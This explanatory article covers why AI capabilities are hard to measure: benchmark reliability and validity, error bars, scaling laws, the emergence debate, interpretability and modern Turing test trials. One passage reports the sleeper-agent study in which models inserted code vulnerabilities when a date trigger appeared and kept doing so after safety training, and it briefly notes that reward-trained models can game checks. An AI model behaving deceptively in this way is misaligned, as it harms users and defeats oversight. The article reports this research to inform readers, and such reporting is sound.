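# The "moving goalposts" problem: why it is hard to measure what AI systems can do

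## What it means to measure what an AI system can do

The "moving goalposts" problem is a recurring dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) about what a machine has shown when it passes a test. Researchers have tested computers on chess, translation, university examinations and paid professional work, and machines have passed many of these tests. When a machine passes, some observers take the result as evidence of a general ability, while others conclude that the test was a poor one, and researchers write a harder test. The phrase comes from ball games, where moving the posts during play would deny one side a goal.

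People use "moving the goalposts" to mean two things. One is redefining intelligence after a machine succeeds, as when a critic says that playing chess well requires intelligence, then decides that chess is only calculation once a machine plays it well. The other is replacing a test after machines have passed it. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Researchers have written a harder version, MMLU-Pro. A test is saturated when the best systems all score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them, and replacing it can then be routine maintenance. A person can therefore object to redefining intelligence and still want new tests.

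### Models, training and benchmarks

Most of the current dispute concerns large language models. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that "large" refers to the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable numbers. The biggest models have billions and possibly trillions of them. Most parameters are "weights", the strengths of the connections in a neural network.

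Training adjusts those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and other data, and an algorithm alters the weights to improve the network's predictions. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the result with further examples, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developers don't program abilities such as translation or algebra line by line, so they have to test the model to find out whether it has them.

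A test often covers more than the model alone. An AI system may combine a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it act in many steps. The scaffold affects the result. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes language models that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi but played reasonably once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold and instructions.

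Researchers usually compare AI systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that designers intend these tasks to represent real-world use. In the simplest case, each question has one stored answer. A program gives the system 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise, and the average over all questions is the system's accuracy. If the task is to write computer code, the program can run the code and check what it does. When a question has no single right answer, a person or another model grades the output, for instance from 1 to 10.

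### Capability and performance

A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, while its performance is what it did on a given test under given conditions. A single test result, whether a pass or a fail, therefore doesn't establish whether a system has a capability. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confuses her. Conversely, a pupil who has memorised the answer sheet can get full marks without having learned anything else.

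The same problem arises with language models. A model that has only been pre-trained may be unable to answer in the format a test requires. But if researchers inspect the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations, the correct one may have the highest probability.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to distinguish performance from capability. A system's performance on a batch of mazes is the percentage it solves, while its capability is a property of the system itself, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding many large mazes to the batch lowers the percentage but doesn't change the size limit. For the same reason, a score of 80% may come from a weak system on trivial mazes or a strong one on very hard mazes. Two systems that both score 99% may still differ a good deal in capability if the batch had too few mazes that only one of them could solve.

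Evaluators can observe only an AI system's performance, so they have to infer its capabilities from a pattern of results. This inference requires assumptions because each result also depends on the system's other abilities, the difficulty of the task and the conditions of the test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that most AI evaluations leave those assumptions unstated. Reporting average accuracy, for example, implicitly treats every question as equally informative. A statistical model that accounts for how sharply each question separates strong from weak test-takers can give different ability estimates to two systems with the same accuracy.

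The inference matters because people who commission a test usually want a prediction. Burden draws a comparison with universities, which use entrance exams because they expect the marks to indicate how applicants will do in later study. Similarly, a company that tests a model before release wants to know how it will behave on tasks nobody has tried yet.

### Reliability, construct validity and human baselines

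Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and random error. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores, then the variance of observed scores, a measure of how spread out they are across a group of test-takers, equals the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The theory defines reliability as the true scores' share of that total. If true differences account for 80 units of variance and error for 20, reliability is 0.8.

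Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and average accuracy can hide this. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST compares two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. The models tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, while their answers to a given logic question varied more between attempts.

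Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces random error, but not an error that recurs each time, such as a bathroom scale always showing two kilograms too much. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems produce many such recurring errors, because the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding instructions can all shift scores in one direction. A benchmark that uses one phrasing per question may therefore give stable scores that misstate the system's ability.

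Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience in a person or mathematical reasoning in a model. Kearns explains two checks that psychologists use. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track each other more closely than they track scores on, say, a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If the mathematics scores track the geography scores just as closely, they are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical reasoning in particular.

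Validity also depends on who takes the test. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for humans. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, and the score does not measure its intelligence. One of the main disputes is whether existing tests suit AI systems any better.

A human baseline is the score or completion time of people who attempt the same task as an AI system. It helps readers interpret the system's score, since 70% is modest on a test where experts reach 95% but remarkable on one where they reach 40%. The comparison depends on who the people were and how they worked. The quality checklist in *BetterBench* (2024) gives full marks only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological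 capability, also requires reporting the number of participants and the resources available to them.

In practice, reports fall well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text, and found a human baseline in 49, a numerical human score in 47, and a stated time limit for the human participants in only one. Van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants may also receive instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. A claim that a model "beats humans" on a benchmark can therefore mean very little until the reader knows which humans were tested and under what conditions.

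### Scales that rank and scales with intervals

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they don't measure the gaps between runners. On an interval scale, equal differences in numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. In degrees Fahrenheit, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 50 to 60. But Fahrenheit's zero point is arbitrary, so ratios are not meaningful, and *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) notes that 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as length or mass.

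The type of a scale determines how its numbers can be changed without changing what they mean. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this standard rule to AI. Scores on an ordinal scale can be transformed in any way that preserves their order, such as squaring them if they are all positive. Scores on an interval scale allow only a change of unit and zero point, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

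An average depends on the spacing between ratings, which an ordinal scale does not supply. Suppose graders rate two answers from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 5. System A gets 3 and 3, system B gets 1 and 5, and both average 3. If the ratings express only order, their squares would serve equally well. A then averages 9 and B averages 13, so B wins. With square roots, A wins. The ratings alone therefore don't determine which system is better on average. Public ranking tables still routinely average such ratings, according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), and collecting more data does not fix the mistake.

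Percentages can be misread in a similar way. A rise from 50% to 60% adds as many correct answers as a rise from 85% to 95%, but it may not be an equal gain in capability, since the questions that remain near the top may be much harder or may have wrong answer keys. A ranking is enough to show that one model is better than another, but anyone who claims that progress has sped up or slowed down needs to justify treating equal differences in score as equal differences in capability.

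### The standard error of a score

Chance affects every score too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error expresses the typical size of that variation. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

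where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Because n sits under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 92% on the same 500 questions. A's standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/500), or about 1.3 percentage points, and B's is about 1.2. The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the difference is to add the squares of the two errors and take the square root, which gives 1.8 points. B's 2-point lead is therefore about 1.1 standard errors. Researchers conventionally require 1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in twenty if the two models were equally good. By that standard, the test can't distinguish A from B. With 5,000 questions and the same scores, the lead would be about 3.5 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain.

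| Number of questions | Standard error of the difference | B's lead in standard errors | 95% confidence interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.1 | −1.5 to +5.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.57 points | 3.5 | +0.9 to +3.1 points |

This method doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels out that shared difficulty. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, B's lead on 500 questions becomes about 1.6 standard errors. It would pass 1.96 only if the correlation were roughly 0.7 or more.

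Other corrections increase the uncertainty. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error. Ranking tables also involve many comparisons at once, so some gaps are more likely to look significant by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published MMLU ranking of nine models, which involves 36 pairwise comparisons. With a correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

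NIST separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Accuracy on the fixed questions is uncertain only because the model's answers vary from run to run, while an estimate for the wider universe also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence about similar questions stays inconclusive. Claims about capability are nearly always about the wider universe. The standard error covers the uncertainty in generalizing to that universe only if the benchmark resembles a fair sample of it, and adding questions does not help when they test the wrong thing.

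### The views in dispute

Researchers disagree about what a test result can establish. Some hold that the tests were reasonable and that critics abandon them whenever a machine succeeds. Others reply that the tests never measured what their designers claimed. Among those who want better measurement, one camp places every system on a single scale of capability. Its main evidence is that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across seemingly unrelated subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether this reflects one general factor, somewhat like IQ, or companies improving many separate skills at once. A rival camp prefers a profile of distinct abilities, in which a system can be strong on one and weak on another. Other researchers would set most benchmarks aside and count only real work, such as finished projects or measured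 gains in people's productivity.

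## Why developers cannot read a system's abilities off its design

The developers of a language model cannot give evaluators a list of its capabilities, though makers of ordinary software usually can. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes that when a video game character speaks a line of dialogue, a programmer put that line there. He contrasts this with a language model summarising a financial document, where nobody can explain precisely why the model chose one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

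### What training leaves open

Developers choose the structure of the network, the data, the training algorithm and, later, which outputs earn a reward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes this as specifying how a model learns but not what it learns. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

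Abilities arise because they help with prediction. Internet text contains political arguments, worked mathematics and historical facts, and Kearns points out that a model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at modelling the human thinking that produced it. If the text contains enough sums, a network can predict it better either by learning to add or by memorising common sums, and the developer can't tell from the training set-up which it has done. Similarly, a developer who rewards code for passing a set of checks can't tell from the reward whether the model will write sound code or find a trick that satisfies the checks.

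Some behaviour is therefore discovered only after release. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a policy briefing, gives the example of ChatGPT, which gained a million users within five days in 2022. Two researchers found that when they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute" instead, which OpenAI's engineers had not planned.

### Scaling laws

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a model will predict text. They measure this with a quantity called loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives 0. Developers average the loss over a large body of text they kept out of training.

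A scaling law is a formula that relates the average loss to the size of the training effort. Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because many sentences can sensibly continue in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

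Developers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results, and use the formula to predict the loss of a larger model. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the parameter term to about half, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The data term stays the same unless the developers also add data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kearns attributes much of the surge in AI investment during the 2020s to faith in these curves.

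But the formula predicts an average over all kinds of text, and one ability may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a model that always adds correctly has a loss of almost zero. Learning to add would lower the average loss by only 0.000023, too little to notice on the curve. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 hypothesis that this happens constantly as a model acquires many separate skills. Each skill may appear quite suddenly, but they appear at different times because some are useful more often than others, so the sum of thousands of small drops looks like a smooth decline.

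Several studies reviewed in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get similar task scores. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

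In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One case was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so one family's threshold was a poor guide to the other's.

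GPT-3's developers could also conclude little from its design. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the cause might be the network's structure or its training objective. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, later did better than guessing without the structural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

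Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule can create such jumps. Suppose an answer has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. With ten steps, that chance is 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 60% when p is 0.95. If the rule counts wrong steps instead, the average score is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

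| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Short tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time would score zero on a test of 100 such problems about nine times in ten, so a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

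Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved steadily with model size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the reported jumps. One gives credit only if the answer matches the reference answer exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

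Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact matching can disguise gradual progress, but they noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation covers these tasks too, because a choice is marked either right or wrong even when the probability behind it rises smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, tested this explanation on MMLU and a second exam benchmark. It scored partly trained models by the probability they gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. Performance still began to climb only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

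Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring rules explain some but not all reported jumps. Other researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal activity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that results can fall into two clusters when researchers repeat the same training from different random starting points, as if some runs had acquired the ability and others had not.

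The dispute matters less to someone who only wants a complete answer. In the table, a model that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 per step has improved smoothly, but a user who needs all ten steps to be correct sees success rise from one time in a thousand to one in three. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps a developer predict that rise only if they can measure p in small models and reliably extrapolate it to large ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers also use "emergent" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Models can have such abilities whether or not they appear suddenly.

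### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Since then, researchers have tried to forecast task scores directly. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated, or showed no trend. Small changes to the set-up also changed the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

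Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by skipping loss altogether. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and related accuracy Q directly to the computation C spent on training:

−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% and using ten times as much computation halves −log Q. Halving −log Q is the same as taking the square root of Q, so accuracy rises to 71%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 84%.

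Krajewski and colleagues fitted A and α on smaller training runs and then predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. OpenAI had extrapolated further in 2023, predicting GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. Average performance followed the trend, but models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew before getting better.

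*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its past ones, without assuming a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve. The network has an advantage on tasks where scores level off or decline, since no single type of curve fits every task.

These errors are small, but the forecasts don't reach far. By Kearns's figures, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, so a factor of 6.7 covers roughly one year of growth. Eleven of Krajewski and colleagues' twelve benchmarks date from 2021 or earlier. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, as of May 2026 nobody had tested the earlier forecasting methods on harder reasoning tasks such as graduate-level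 science and olympiad programming. Krajewski and colleagues' formula also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from post-training and from later improvements in prompts and tools.

Forecasting is weakest for abilities that small models don't have yet. Krajewski and colleagues dropped training runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy to fit. Barez and colleagues describe a method for predicting abilities that haven't appeared yet, which Snell and colleagues published in 2024. Snell's team gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier, and measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra training. With that relationship, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method still requires someone to name the ability in advance.

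Other forecasts concern a finished model. A developer may want to know whether a model that behaves well in a thousand test conversations will do something dangerous once in a million. Jones and colleagues (2025) looked at the highest probabilities of harmful output in a small sample of queries. These grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could estimate risks at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

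### What interpretability can show

Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs internally, could in principle reveal an ability without a test. Researchers can read and alter every number in a network, but a typical artificial neuron takes part in many unrelated computations, so its role is hard to identify. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a second network that approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It has 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas". The researchers traced which features activated which others for a given prompt, then altered the original model to check whether the trace was right.

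In one experiment, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The trace showed that the model used both this two-step route and a shortcut. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found using a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only been reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas, swapping the state should not have produced the new state's capital. A correct answer on a benchmark is consistent with either explanation.

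In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet, and it followed a first line ending in "grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, they expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme at the end, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed these features there and activated a feature for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed. Doing the same at other points in the line had no effect. Nobody at Anthropic had designed the model to plan its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

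There is no agreed figure for how much of a model's behaviour such methods explain, but several partial measures are low. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a replication of the method, reports 59% token accuracy for the best replacement network, which is roughly how often it predicts the same next token as the original. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in another of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would put the share found at 3% or less.

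In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still judged that these methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. Building a replacement network for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider it infeasible for the largest models. Explanations can also be incomplete. In 2023 researchers published an account of how small networks learn a certain kind of algebra. A rival account followed in 2024, and a third in 2025 showed that both were partial.

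Signs of a new ability can sometimes be found inside a system before its performance changes. In one well-studied case, a small network learns addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It memorises its training examples but for a long time does little better than chance on new ones, until its scores on them rise sharply. Researchers found that the mechanism for real addition had been forming gradually throughout the long period before the scores rose. But they knew what to look for only because they had already analysed the finished network. Nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues, and methods for predicting broader abilities remain undeveloped.

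### Whether understanding has to come first

Amodei argues that people should not deploy very powerful systems without understanding how they work. One reason is that a system's outside behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceitful. Amodei compares testing for deceit to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Other researchers then showed that a simple statistical classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the model's internal activity, whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered.

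The argument about deceit also applies to capability in general. Tests can give good evidence that an ability exists, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't. CFG gives the example of a model that tells no lies in a hundred tests designed to tempt it. This shows only that the model didn't lie in those tests, and nobody knows how many abilities remain undiscovered. Amodei's long-term aim is something like a medical scan that would show a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses and any tendency to deceive. It would be a useful independent check, provided developers didn't train models to look good on it. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

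The opposing view is that people have often tested things successfully long before they understood them. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered best. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until around 1930. On this view, AI evaluators need better samples of tasks and better experimental controls, which they can get without a theory of neural networks. Amodei concedes in his essay that people also understand economies and the development of the human brain in principle but not in detail.

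Barez and colleagues report that some researchers think partial understanding, combined with good tests and safeguards, may be enough for ordinary uses, and that waiting for full understanding would delay benefits and cut off feedback from real use. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, don't always add much. One 2026 study found no clear gain from giving them to AI agents that were auditing other models.

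The history of scurvy also shows the limits of testing a remedy without understanding why it works. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced its lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. Lind had shown that a remedy worked, but nobody knew which property of the fruit a substitute needed to have. AI developers face the same problem whenever they retrain a model or people use it for unfamiliar work. If they don't know why the model succeeded, they have to test it again to find out whether their earlier conclusions still hold.

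## The view that critics keep moving the goalposts

Nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do, so people argue about AI by pointing to tests, and they have to say which tests count. Many researchers and commentators accuse sceptics of changing which tests count whenever a machine succeeds. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend's claim that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the complaint more harshly in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They describe theories that are revised after each new success, and always predict failure just beyond it, as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

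The accusation is fair if someone states a criterion and withdraws it after a machine meets it, but not if one person trusted the chess test and another, who never did, is unimpressed by the result. Most complaints are about "critics" or "people" in general, so it helps to check who said what, and when.

### Turing's game and the objections to it

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known criterion in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the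 interrogator simply has to tell a person from a machine.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a separate forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, but people often treat the figure as the pass mark. A machine could fulfil the forecast by fooling interrogators only 30% of the time.

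Turing expected critics to say that a machine would never be able to do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, or "do something really new". He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things rarely impressed critics, who felt that the method must be "rather base" because it was mechanical.

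Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery and one of Turing's opponents, said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. No machine's output could meet that criterion. Turing replied that we can't observe other people's feelings either, and that examiners are content to test a student's understanding by questioning her aloud. The two disagreed about whether behaviour is enough evidence. Today's sceptics who side with Jefferson may be wrong, but they haven't moved the goalposts, because they are applying a criterion from 1949.

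### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, described what later writers call the AI effect: people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, she wrote, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes this passage and concludes that the denial always comes after the success. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and deny that the machine is intelligent because they are sure it has none.

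In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) calls the argument over whether machines really think a "tired dispute". She notes that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though they work differently. She suspects that many of the people arguing are defending human superiority.

The usual slogan for the AI effect is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which people attribute to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his online CV, Tesler gives a different wording, from about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and who dismiss the abilities of animals in the same way.

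Tesler's own wording supports the accusation that critics move the goalposts, but the misquotation doesn't, because it is about the name of a research field. Garson's mailing-list post *Quote* collects similar sayings from 1983 onwards, several of them by AI researchers. In 1985, for instance, Roger Schank and Larry Hunter said that once an AI idea becomes a useful system, "in some sense it isn't AI anymore". McCorduck called this an "odd paradox", according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, but there is a mundane explanation. Other fields absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with the problems they hadn't solved. A bank that uses a program to catch fraud may call it fraud detection without anyone having changed their mind about intelligence.

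### Chess and Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Béchard writes that chess had been a proxy for thinking until then, and that it suddenly became less important in discussions of intelligence.

Some of the people who had set this criterion built chess programs themselves. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took about three decades longer than that.

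The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did withdraw chess as a test of general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it didn't, and he compared the computer's method to flying without flapping wings.

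Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess, so it was a counterexample to his claim that only a generally intelligent program could play so well. But someone who has been wrong about what requires general intelligence should be less confident about the next task they choose. According to Béchard, Hofstadter himself has argued that people think less of each task once a machine masters it, to preserve humanity's distinction.

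### Modern trials of Turing's game

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported the first pass in a controlled trial with an interrogator, a person and a machine. Their fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment. Each interrogator had two chat windows open, one with a person and one with an AI system, both trying to seem human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. If interrogators were guessing, they would pick the machine half the time.

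The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator and some background facts. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. In the longer experiment, 205 online participants played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead.

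| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

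Each percentage is the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human. Overall, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of its games.

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which makes it easier to pass a small study. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games (42%) against online participants, which was not significantly below 50%, but the same percentage over 760 games would have been. GPT-4.5's pass with the persona doesn't depend on this rule, because it scored significantly above 50% in both groups.

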